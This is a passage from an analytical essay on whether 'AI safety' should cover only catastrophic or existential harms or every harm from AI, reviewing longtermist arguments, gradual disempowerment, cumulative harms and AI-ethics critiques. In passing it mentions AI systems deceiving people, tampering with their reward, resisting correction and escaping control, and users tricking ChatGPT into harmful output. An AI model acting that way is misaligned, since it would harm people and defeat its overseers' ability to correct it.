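Bostrom also assumes that the population will stay large for as long as the Earth can support it. Demographers expect it to peak by 2100, at no more than 11 or 12 billion, and then shrink. If fertility settles at about 1.66 births per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born. By contrast, the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, has used a figure of 50 quadrillion future people as an illustration. New technology might reverse the decline by making it easier to raise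 children, but Thorstad points out that washing machines and disposable nappies didn't reverse it. If so few people are still to come, wars and famines matter more relative to extinction. Thorstad cites work suggesting that such a shock could prevent between 1% and 10% as many future lives as extinction would.

Under the formula, a higher r makes surviving this century less valuable, yet people who think the world is very dangerous usually take the danger as a reason to concentrate on extinction. Their standard reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Even a 1% chance that the risk will drop to one in a million per century adds about 10,000 centuries to the expected length of the future, whereas a constant risk of 20% gives four or five. Thorstad's corrections therefore don't refute the extinction-only view,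 but they can leave it dependent on an unlikely and enormous future, and some people will refuse to base present decisions on one.

### Survival and what comes after it

MacAskill and Assadi (2026) criticise maxipok from within longtermism in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They accept that the far future matters enormously, but deny that survival should be the only aim. They imagine a century in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5% worse for as long as it lasted. If a future without that government is worth 100, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the government and 1 × 95 = 95 with it. Following maxipok would mean choosing the government, even though its expected value is lower.

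For any action x and a baseline b in which the money or time is wasted, MacAskill and Assadi write the change in expected value as:

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The first term is the gain from a better chance of survival, in the example 0.01 × 100 = 1. The second term is the change in how good the future is, 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Anyone following maxipok considers only the gain of 1.

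The rule would still work if every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly perfect. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out.

Another defence is that value has a ceiling, so that a happy and free society of a hundred billion people would already be close to it. But suffering doesn't seem to have a matching floor, since a hell with ten times as many people seems about ten times worse. Bad futures could then vary enormously in how bad they are, and reducing the risk of the worst ones might be better than making survival more likely.

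Or perhaps the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost anything else people might do with them, so that only a future devoted to it is worth much. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they think it wouldn't justify the rule even if true. Different groups might divide up space, and only some of them might use their share in the best way. The future's value could then fall anywhere between almost nothing and the best possible, depending on how much those groups got.

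*Better Futures*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, compares how much could be gained by making survival more likely with how much could be gained by improving the future if humanity survives. In its example, the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century is 80%, and a surviving humanity would on average achieve a tenth of what it could. Making survival certain would multiply the expected value of the future by 1.25, while achieving everything possible after surviving would multiply it by ten. These figures are assumptions, and a large gap doesn't mean that anybody knows how to close it.

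One commenter on *Against Maxipok* said that maxipok may be a useful rule of thumb even if its strict form is false. A fund's staff can at least form a view on whether a project makes extinction less likely, but they would struggle to say whether it makes the world 5% better in the year 3000. Still, the paper's argument is awkward for anyone who defends an extinction threshold by appealing to the far future, because longtermists who accept it have reason to support projects that prevent no deaths, such as treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, or a temporary ban on claiming territory in space.

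### Mass death too

Shulman and Thornley prefer not to rest the case on future generations because they think the longtermist argument "overshoots". If the loss of future people outweighed everything else, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from the living for tiny reductions in risk. They could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never had contact with the outside world. To pay for this, they would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, which no democratic government could keep up for long.

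The risk to people now alive is large enough to matter on its own. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a 17% chance, over the next hundred years, of an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Spread evenly, that is 1.85% per decade, which gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such an event within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They calculate that if one were prevented in 2035, about 80% of the years of life saved in the United States would belong to people already alive in 2025.

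Shulman and Thornley think that a policy based on present people's interests would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. The two policies differ mainly on projects like the refuge, which does badly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it would save very few of the people now alive, but which could be the reason humanity recovers. Shulman and Thornley would have governments build refuges only if present voters were willing to pay. A longtermist might object that concern about extinction need not depend on counting future people. In *The Precipice*, Ord also appeals to what we owe the past generations that handed civilisation down to us.

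Although Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe by 5 billion deaths, their argument doesn't depend on that threshold or any other. Their calculation assigns an American life the same dollar value whether a nuclear winter or a traffic accident ends it. They note that their pandemic measures would be worth the money even if the measures prevented only disasters about as bad as COVID-19. One estimate puts the cost of that pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. An extinction-only rule would exclude this benefit.

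The two thresholds differ most when the choice is between reducing a moderate chance of mass death and reducing a small chance of extinction. Suppose one hazard has a 5% chance of killing ten million people, an expected loss of 500,000 lives. Another has a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people, an expected loss of 8 million. If only people now alive count, the extinction hazard is 16 times worse. If its probability were 0.001% instead, the expected loss would be 80,000 lives, and the first hazard would be about six times worse.

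| Lives that extinction would cost | Expected loss at 0.1% | Expected loss at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion now alive | 8 million | 80,000 |
| Those and 30 billion still to be born | 38 million | 380,000 |
| Those now alive and a trillion still to be born | About 1 billion | About 10 million |
| Bostrom's 10¹⁶ | 10 trillion | 100 billion |

If the chance of extinction is 0.001%, counting future lives makes extinction the worse risk only if it would mean the loss of more than 50 billion lives in total. If the demographic forecast of thirty billion is right, the risk to ten million people is still worse. Thorstad gets roughly a trillion lives for a population that has ten billion lives a century and faces a 1% risk of extinction each century. On that figure, the extinction risk is 20 times worse than the risk to ten million people, and on Bostrom's it is 200,000 times worse.

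The figures in the table also depend on the population recovering from the ten million deaths, so that later generations are no smaller. Ten million is one in 800 of the people now alive. If the deaths made every later generation smaller by the same fraction, the 5% hazard would stay about six times worse than the 0.001% one however many future people we counted, because the loss would grow in proportion to their number. The extinction-only view therefore requires both a large future and a recovery by the survivors, including those in Parfit's example.

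Counting only present people can also justify risks that few supporters of a threshold would want to accept. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes that perspective and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. On many of the assumptions Bostrom tried, even a high probability of catastrophe is worth accepting. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reports that in some cases the best choice is to launch immediately at a 95% risk of doom. As a crude calculation, a 5% chance of living another 800 years has the same expected length as the 40 years that somebody might otherwise have left.

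Häggström finds this focus very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, and notes that Bostrom is explicit about the limitation. Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem because the AI part of their package funds research and governance work, and their calculation includes no harm from delay. A proposal to stop AI development for thirty years would have to count the people who would die waiting for cures.

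### Slow decline

Both thresholds so far apply to harm from an event. In *The Precipice*, Ord explicitly takes a catastrophe to be a "single decisive event rather than any combination of events". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive picture and contrasts it with an accumulative one.

On the decisive path, somebody builds a superintelligence with the wrong goal. Because power grids, factories and markets are closely connected, it can reach nearly all of them. Every resource it takes makes it more capable and harder to stop, until humans can no longer intervene. On the accumulative path, many ordinary AI systems each do some local damage, which spreads from one part of society to others. Workers who lose their jobs to automation may lose trust in their government, for instance, and may lose more if it responds to protests with more surveillance. Each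 disruption leaves society less able to deal with the next. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario called MISTER, set in 2040. The name stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then attackers use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who no longer believe any official source can't agree on what is happening. Hospitals and communications fail, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

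A blackout across three continents would by itself meet most thresholds for catastrophic harm, so a catastrophe fund could pay to protect the grids. But the fund might refuse to pay for work on the fake videos or the surveillance, even though they make the blackout impossible to recover from in this scenario. Kasirzadeh concludes that separating social risks from existential ones is a mistake. The scenario doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it justifies work only on social harms that weaken society's ability to recover, and a biased hiring tool may or may not be one of them. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications.

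Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but it offers little evidence that the world can't recover from them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a decline that requires no final shock. Economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't run without people. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders.

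Suppose AI systems then become cheaper and better than people at nearly all of this work. Companies and countries that kept humans in charge would fall behind competitors that didn't. As institutions came to depend less on people, they would have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens because they don't need their taxes.

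Kulveit and colleagues expect that using one institution to correct another would move the problem rather than solve it. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. Meanwhile, the companies use their profits to influence public opinion and the law. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and they may not be able to keep themselves alive.

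In this account, the harm could occur without any AI system disobeying anyone. It would be structural, meaning that it comes from the interaction of many people, firms and systems, with no single one at fault. It might also cause no deaths for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may be richer than ever while losing influence. Economic growth could hide that loss. Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent loss of this kind is an existential catastrophe even if everyone lives comfortably, so a threshold for existential risk would include it. An extinction-only threshold would include it only if the decline eventually killed everyone, which Kulveit and colleagues think is plausible.

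Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts leave out how societies push back. In these accounts, nearly all feedback loops make things worse, and people slide towards disaster without organising any serious opposition. Jedlička instead expects strikes, political movements and major conflict, perhaps long before the most advanced systems arrive, because people react to what they think is coming. Fear of mass unemployment could bring down a government or lead to a ban while most people still have jobs, just as a rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail by causing customers to withdraw their money.

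This is a good reason to doubt any single forecast of steady decline. It is a weaker objection to Kulveit and colleagues than it may appear, since they argue that AI would weaken people's means of resistance at the same time, for example by making strikes pointless and helping police to predict protests. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will organise while their labour and votes still give them some power. History can't settle this, because no earlier technology could replace workers, soldiers and officials at once. Conflict isn't necessarily reassuring either, since a violent struggle over AI could also kill a great many people.

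### One death a week

A threshold can also exclude a much simpler harm. If a health-advice chatbot sometimes tells people with chest pain to rest, and so contributes to one death a week, it contributes to 52 deaths a year and 520 in a decade without ever causing a mass-casualty event. A clause that covers only single incidents with at least 50 deaths would include an explosion that killed 50 people but not the chatbot.

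The chatbot causes cumulative harm, in which many small events add up to a large total. This differs from Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, where disruptions make one another worse. Fifty-two deaths a year for ten years come to 520 deaths, but they need not weaken a society or bring it closer to collapse. Someone who rejects the MISTER scenario as far-fetched could still think it absurd to ignore the chatbot.

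A yearly threshold of 50 deaths would include the chatbot and keep a definite number. But it would be harder to apply than a rule about single events, because someone has to decide which deaths to count together. If the company sells the same model under ten names, each product contributes to about five deaths a year and none reaches 50. Adding up deaths by company would prevent this, but then a large firm with many fairly safe products could exceed the limit while a small firm with one dangerous product stayed under it.

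Causes are also harder to establish. After an explosion, investigators know which deaths to examine. The chatbot's victims look like other people who died of heart attacks, and some would have died whatever it had told them. To find the 52, researchers would need records of who used the chatbot, what it said, and how many similar people die without it. Even then, they might only be able to estimate that it contributed to between 20 and 90 deaths, so they couldn't tell whether it had reached a threshold of 50.

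A fixed yearly total also penalises widely used products. If a hundred million people use the chatbot, 52 deaths may be a better record than that of the telephone helplines it replaced, and the chatbot may have sent thousands of other users to hospital in time. A rate per user would correct for this, but it could allow a very large number of deaths if there were enough users. Subtracting the lives saved would instead measure whether the product does more good than harm, and a product can do that while still killing people through a fault that would be easy to fix.

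A yearly total is also harder to apply in advance. A single-event rule only requires people to judge whether a system could cause a disaster of a certain size, but a yearly total also requires them to predict how many people will use a product and how often it will fail. They may not know whether the total has been reached until the year is nearly over. A regulator with good health records could accept this delay. A research funder choosing between proposals would find it much harder, since the most useful time to study the chatbot's advice is before anybody has died.

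Yearly death totals wouldn't capture gradual disempowerment, because people could lose their influence without dying. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of GDP that goes to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much of what people watch and read was made mainly by humans. They admit that we lack outside reference points for judging how well whole societies serve human interests. Even with perfect figures, we wouldn't yet know whether the danger begins when AI systems make 30% of major corporate decisions or 80%. Kasirzadeh would base such thresholds on risk assessments, past trends and expert opinion, and update them as society changes. That is sensible for monitoring a slow process, but it makes it harder for people to know in advance what counts, which is much of a threshold's appeal.

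## The case for counting every harm

Defining AI safety without a threshold avoids the problem of where to set one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the fullest argument for that position. Their definition includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm comes from developing those systems or deploying them. It therefore includes harms that happen before anyone uses a product, such as the carbon emissions from training a model or the distress of workers who label its training data.

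Many people in the field already define AI safety broadly, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain that they then talk and act as if only catastrophe counted. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for instance, first lists accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risks. Most of the evidence comes from definitions like this, forum pages and mission statements. It is better evidence that the field emphasizes catastrophe than that it excludes other harms, since researchers can give catastrophe most of their attention without turning away people who work on other harms.

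### Two tests for a definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what it would be best for the term "AI safety" to mean, rather than what it has meant up to now, a method that philosophers call conceptual engineering. In their view, a good definition should explain what unites the research that people already accept as AI safety, and using it should help to reduce harm from AI. A definition can help with this because it sets the boundaries of the field, which affect what its members read, who gets its grants and which experts lawmakers consult.

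To apply the first test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini look at what AI safety researchers do. Most technical work consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers try to make them resist hostile inputs, train them on human preferences, or work out what happens inside them. These methods aren't specific to catastrophic harms, so a definition limited to catastrophes from future systems would exclude much of the work that everyone treats as central. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that many feared catastrophes are larger versions of familiar harms. For example, AI could permanently disempower citizens by undermining democracy, and misinformation researchers already study smaller harms of this kind.

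These experiments are only loosely connected to philosophical work on whether an intelligent agent would seek power, because the two share the aim of preventing harm but no methods. Firefighters and vaccine researchers both aim to prevent deaths, yet they work in separate fields. The case for treating work on different harms as one field is strongest where the causes or techniques overlap, as they do for misinformation and the loss of democracy, and much weaker for an audit of a hiring tool and a theory of power-seeking agents.

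For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare imaginary research communities. One chooses projects and consults experts solely according to how much harm they would help prevent. Another considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and a third accepts only the methods of safety engineering. The second community automatically passes over some projects that would have reduced harm, so it is likely to reduce less harm overall.

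Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that a catastrophe-only field would judge research by the wrong criteria, which they call gatekeeping. If two papers reported similar experiments on a present-day model, but only one explained how the results might apply to more dangerous future systems, only that one would count as AI safety research, although the experimental contribution is the same. People who already think AI safety is about catastrophe are the most likely to write such an explanation, so the restriction would select for a belief rather than for good research.

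Their own definition has a milder form of the same problem, because it depends on what a project aims to do. If two teams make an image classifier more reliable, and one wants to prevent accidents while the other wants to win a competition, only the first is doing AI safety. Still, almost anyone can sincerely say they want to prevent harm, whereas many good researchers don't believe their work affects human survival.

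Finally, they warn about developers who talk about safety while resisting regulation, which critics call "safety-washing". A broad definition of safety wouldn't prevent this, because a developer could still count its filter for rude language as safety work and neglect to test whether its model helps people make weapons. Under either definition, outsiders need to know which harms the company has dealt with, and they can't learn that from the word "safety".

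### What still falls outside

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition leaves out many moral questions about AI. Questions about power and legitimacy, for example, often have little to do with preventing harm. Suppose a city let an algorithm decide who gets public housing, and it made better decisions than the officials had. Residents could still ask who gave it the authority. Research on that question would usually fall outside AI safety, although the definition does include work on the harm that concentrated power causes.

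Justice for people AI has already harmed is also mostly a separate aim. Compensation for a rejected applicant from the company that sold a biased hiring tool doesn't prevent the original harm, though it may encourage other companies to be more careful. Explaining a decision to the applicant so that they can challenge it may be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve future decisions. Work on using AI to do good, such as creating new forms of political representation, is outside the field too.

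A less obvious exclusion is research that questions what counts as harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that most safety work assumes that some outcome is harmful and that people can measure it. Work that reduces the gap between two groups' scores on a hiring test fits this description, but work arguing that no such number can measure fairness may not. AI ethics would therefore still need to be a separate field, partly to tell safety researchers when they are measuring the wrong thing.

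### Would an open field choose well?

The argument from harm reduction is partly true by definition, because a field that always chose the projects that prevented the most harm would prevent more than one that ruled some of those projects out. But no real field chooses that well, so the useful comparison is between a field open to all harms and one limited to catastrophic harms, when both rank projects imperfectly.

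Conference papers give some idea of how researchers distribute their effort. Silva and Oduro counted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, using the narrow definition of AI safety in AI companies' own risk policies. Of these, 761 were on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Another 422 were on red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and 398 were on training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

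This doesn't prove that researchers neglected the catastrophes they talk about. Silva and Oduro's classifier assigned each paper one main topic from its title and abstract, so a method for detecting deception inside a model could count as interpretability. AI companies publish a lot of research outside these conferences. But about 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, while about 1% studied people. It is reasonable to suspect that researchers often choose a problem because they can test a solution quickly on a computer.

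AI ethics has no severity threshold, and its papers are unevenly distributed too. Of the 4,226 that Silva and Oduro counted, 883 were about the fair allocation of things like jobs and loans, 58 about labour and data work, 33 about environmental and societal impact, and 27 about surveillance and policing. Unfair allocation probably doesn't do 33 times as much harm as surveillance and policing. It could still deserve more papers if research can do more about it, but the imbalance is at least as likely to be due to the availability of convenient data sets.

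Funding doesn't seem to track merit very closely either. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history based on 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, reports that funding and research attention rarely coincide, and that one tends to follow the other by years. This is modest evidence, because a delay doesn't show whether the money eventually went to the right place, but it makes it hard to assume that an open field would quickly move its resources to where they would prevent the most harm.

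Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the worry that catastrophe work would lose out in a field that counts every harm. They reply that it wouldn't get priority automatically, but would still get it if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. If it didn't, a field devoted to it would be the less safe choice. The logic is sound, but they assume that a field open to every harm can recognise which projects would prevent the most harm, and that is in doubt. They themselves say that technical work on existing systems is much easier to assess, which supports the worry that open competition favours whatever is easiest to measure.

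Specialising could also reduce more harm by helping people choose better projects. Suppose the staff of a catastrophe fund know enough about pathogens and computer security to prevent 80% of the harm that perfect choices among catastrophe projects would prevent. The staff of a general fund must also understand employment law and hospital software, so they achieve only 60% in any area. If catastrophe projects are the best use of the money, the specialist fund prevents a third more harm. The general fund does better only if the projects the specialists exclude are more than a third better than catastrophe projects and its staff realise it.

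These percentages are invented, but they show that a defender of either view would need to know both how much harm the excluded projects could prevent and how much worse people choose when they have to compare every project.

A broad field can have specialists. One funder could run separate programmes on bias, accidents and pathogens, each with its own experts. The funder would still have to compare the programmes to divide money among them, but only once a year rather than for each application. So the objection doesn't defeat the definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's recommendation that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams looks less secure, because two kinds of work in the same field can still need different people.

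Their other recommendations are easier to accept. They want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to publish at the same venues and follow each other's work, so that someone studying deception by AI systems can learn from research on misinformation. Roytburg and Miller found that more than 80% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want political discussions of AI safety to include experts on both kinds of harm. This may be the best reason to call both kinds of work "AI safety". Researchers on bias could in principle prevent just as much harm under another label, but not if lawmakers consult only people they regard as safety experts.

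### What safety researchers already publish

Another argument for breadth is that AI safety research is already broad. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tested this by reviewing the published literature. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases of academic papers, for work whose title, abstract and keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". Papers also had to mention a stage in a system's life, such as design, training, operation or deletion.

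The search produced 2,666 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found another 117 by starting from 11 influential papers and following citations. They read the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, and removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation, or dealt with an application too specific to offer wider lessons. That left 383, about one in seven. They sorted these into eight types of risk, which the table lists from most to least common.

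| Type of risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A system makes mistakes on mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data |
| Lack of monitoring | People can't tell what a system is doing, or why |
| System misspecification | Developers misunderstand what a system needs to do, or can't update it when that changes |
| Lack of control enforcement | A system pursues goals that differ from people's preferences, or is unsafe in its wider setting |
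| Unsafe exploration | A system that learns by trial and error does damage while it learns |
| Adversarial attacks | Somebody designs inputs or corrupts training data to make a system fail |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training, and the system can't cope |
| Undesirable behaviour | A system tampers with its own reward, rewrites itself or resists correction |

Papers that directly discuss existential risk form the smallest group, but some work in the other groups is also relevant to catastrophe. Misaligned goals, for instance, come under lack of control enforcement, the fourth most common type. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that only a very small fraction of the papers explicitly addressed extinction, and that about two-thirds proposed or tested a practical way to reduce some risk.

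The search terms probably influenced the order of the table. Statisticians and engineers call a method "robust" when it works well despite bad data, so a search for "robust" will find many papers on noise and outliers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept only papers with a safety motivation, which helps, but someone who reserves "AI safety" for catastrophe could still say that many of these papers are ordinary machine learning. Silva and Oduro classify general robustness work separately from safety.

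The search also ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Silva and Oduro count 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 1,862 (85%) appeared in 2024 and 2025. The two projects define safety differently, so a later search wouldn't necessarily have included all of them. But the field may have changed a lot as these papers were written, so we can't infer from the review what AI safety researchers mostly do now.

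Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out most preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and all discussions on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. They acknowledge that these forums are central to certain communities. Those communities include many of the people most worried about extinction, so the review probably understates how much work on extinction risk exists. This makes it a poor basis for estimating what share of all AI safety research concerns catastrophe.

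The review does show that a large peer-reviewed literature on safe AI has nothing explicit to do with extinction, so researchers have not used "AI safety" to mean only the study of existential risk. But how they have used the term can't settle what the field ought to do. The review also gives little support for including the hiring audit. It covers mainly engineering problems. None of its eight types is discrimination, its search terms didn't include "bias" or "fairness", and a study of one hiring tool might have been too specific to keep.

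Kasirzadeh also makes a practical argument for a broad approach to AI safety. People can agree that driverless cars should obey speed limits and that AI systems used in finance should resist manipulation, even if they never agree on the probability of extinction. If lawmakers had to settle that probability before acting, they might leave the other problems unaddressed. Kasirzadeh proposes tests of how well models resist attacks, confidential reporting of near misses, public tools for inspecting models, and panels of experts from several disciplines who would audit systems and check developers' claims.

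Kasirzadeh answers the objection that today's fixes won't work on a superintelligence by arguing that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps. Early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures. This won't convince anyone who expects the first serious failure of a superintelligence to leave no chance to learn from it. But the proposals could reduce a lot of harm even if that expectation is right.

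### Whose harms count

Some critics in AI ethics go further than asking for equal treatment and would rather people stopped talking about extinction. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, whose title refers to their 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, that the letter ignored harms already happening. They listed the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without permission, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

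They also objected to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds", which in their view attributes to machines what companies and their managers do. If people say an AI system discriminated against an applicant, they may forget to ask who built it, who bought it and who decided not to test it. Gebru and colleagues want the law to hold developers responsible for what their products generate, and to make them disclose their training data and model designs.

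Their other main demand was about who decides. They agreed with the letter that unelected technology leaders shouldn't make these decisions, but they didn't want academics who depend on the industry's money to make them either. They wanted a say for migrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering a model's output, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. These people know things about AI that a laboratory can't learn by testing a model. For example, a filter may pass all its designers' tests and still harm the people who have to label examples for it.

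Gebru and colleagues dismiss the longer-term dangers as imaginary, so they don't argue for counting every harm. They replace a restriction based on severity with one based on whether the harm is already happening. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject both restrictions. Their definition includes everything on the critics' list that causes harm, and also the research on powerful future systems that the critics consider a distraction.

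The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They point to wrongful arrests, wage theft by automated management systems, and discrimination in housing and health care. They dismiss the danger of extinction partly by arguing that language models can't reason, and compare the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, a toy that gives vague answers to any question. That comparison is weaker now that models are far more capable, so critics need another reason to think that dangerous systems are imaginary. But the wrongful arrests are just as serious whether or not the models can reason.

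Bender and Hanna also think that warnings of doom help to sell the technology. Horgan, in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, summarises their argument that such warnings imply that AI is extraordinarily powerful and that the public must trust its makers to keep everyone safe. Three years after the pause letter, Bender was still criticising the companies' warnings, telling the BBC that they drew attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). Companies may well benefit from sounding powerful, but a profitable warning can still be true, so the motive is a reason to check the warning with people who don't sell AI.

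Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the problem to the origins of the movement to build AGI. They group seven overlapping schools of thought, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL, and argue that these grew out of the twentieth-century eugenics movement. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says that people in the movement use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups. A shameful ancestry is a good reason to look for inherited prejudice in how people define intelligence or choose whose interests to consider, but it isn't evidence about whether an AI system could escape control.

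Silva and Oduro looked for such neglect in published research. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as if he represented all humanity. Of the 2,182 safety papers they examined, eight mentioned race in the title or abstract, and none named Black communities. Only 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm is called "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who is harmed rather than how severely.

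The counts don't establish this conclusion. A field concerned with events that would kill everyone has little reason to name any particular community, and Silva and Oduro didn't measure how severe the harms in each paper were. To support their conclusion, they would need to find cases where researchers treated harms of similar size as safety problems when those harms fell on richer or whiter groups.

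A smaller finding is stronger evidence for counting every harm. Several papers showed that tools meant to make language models safer, including filters for toxic language, harmed some users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers presented even this work as ethics rather than safety. If safety researchers leave such harms to another field, they may not notice when their own work causes them.

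Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) make a more moderate case in *AI and the falling sky*, published in a medical ethics journal. They call for a "wide-angle lens", which means taking existential risk seriously alongside other dangers, including nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections. They think it would be inconsistent to halt AI because it might end humanity while doing little about these other dangers. That is true, although a government could also be consistent by doing more about all of them. They also want people to consider how AI could help people survive, for example by speeding up the search for new antibiotics.

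They share the concern about who speaks for humanity. Technology leaders have a financial interest in how the public sees AI, and longtermists, who claim to consider everyone's interests, come mostly from a narrow group of wealthy Western countries. A review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found that the United States and Britain produced more than a third of the principles and that no African or South American country was represented. But those guidelines dealt with AI ethics, not only catastrophic harm, so a broader field would have the same problem unless it also changed who took part.

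Jecker and colleagues suggest that wider participation could change the moral reasoning too. Longtermists tend to add up everybody's wellbeing impartially, while the southern African ethic of ubuntu starts from relationships and allows people to give some priority to those close to them. Ubuntu can still include concern for the future, since some African philosophers see past, present and future generations as one community. Jecker and colleagues think that solidarity among people alive today could build the trust countries need to deal with existential threats. If so, work on fairness might help prevent catastrophes in ways that project-by-project estimates would leave out.

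### Häggström's answer

Häggström thinks the critics usually skip the main question, which is whether AI poses an existential risk at all. They are right that the money should go elsewhere if it doesn't, but trying to silence the people who study the risk is a serious mistake if it does. Häggström treats the separate complaint that focusing on catastrophe takes attention from present harms as an empirical question that the early studies haven't settled.

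Häggström argues that evolution produced the human brain by crude trial and error, so it would be strange if nothing more intelligent were possible. He also argues that a more intelligent machine with the wrong goals wouldn't need a body to pursue them, because it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. Despite the uncertainties, he thinks it would be reckless to assume that this danger is decades away.

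The argument also doesn't depend on longtermism, which Gebru and colleagues blame for the neglect of present harms. Häggström accepts the longtermist case but, like Shulman and Thornley, prefers to stress the danger to people now alive. This emphasis also answers Jecker and colleagues' point that people aren't wronged by never coming to exist, because an extinction would wrong everyone alive at the time.

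Häggström is harsher about Gebru and Torres. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's remark about smarter machines and discrimination but leave out the ending, where Hinton calls discrimination urgent too. Silva and Oduro end the quotation at the same place. Leaving out the ending makes it easier to think that Hinton dismissed discrimination, when he was ranking it as the smaller of two dangers.

Häggström's own speculation about the critics is weaker. He suggests that they may have joked about science fiction until they believed the risk was silly, or that people used to thinking about privileged and marginalised groups may struggle to grasp a danger that would kill everyone equally. He calls this the most speculative part of the essay. Like the argument about TESCREAL's ancestry, it concerns why people hold a belief, so it can't show whether the belief is true.

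The more useful suggestion is that both groups share an opponent, the "accelerationists", who want companies to develop AI with few restrictions and play down nearly all of its risks. Häggström concedes that the critics have some reason to be suspicious, since the heads of the leading AI companies signed a warning about extinction and then kept racing to build more powerful systems. But soon after ChatGPT came out, users tricked it into producing racist insults and instructions for making methamphetamine. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Häggström quotes, concluded that the companies didn't know how to control their AI systems, and that neither group would get what it wanted until they did.

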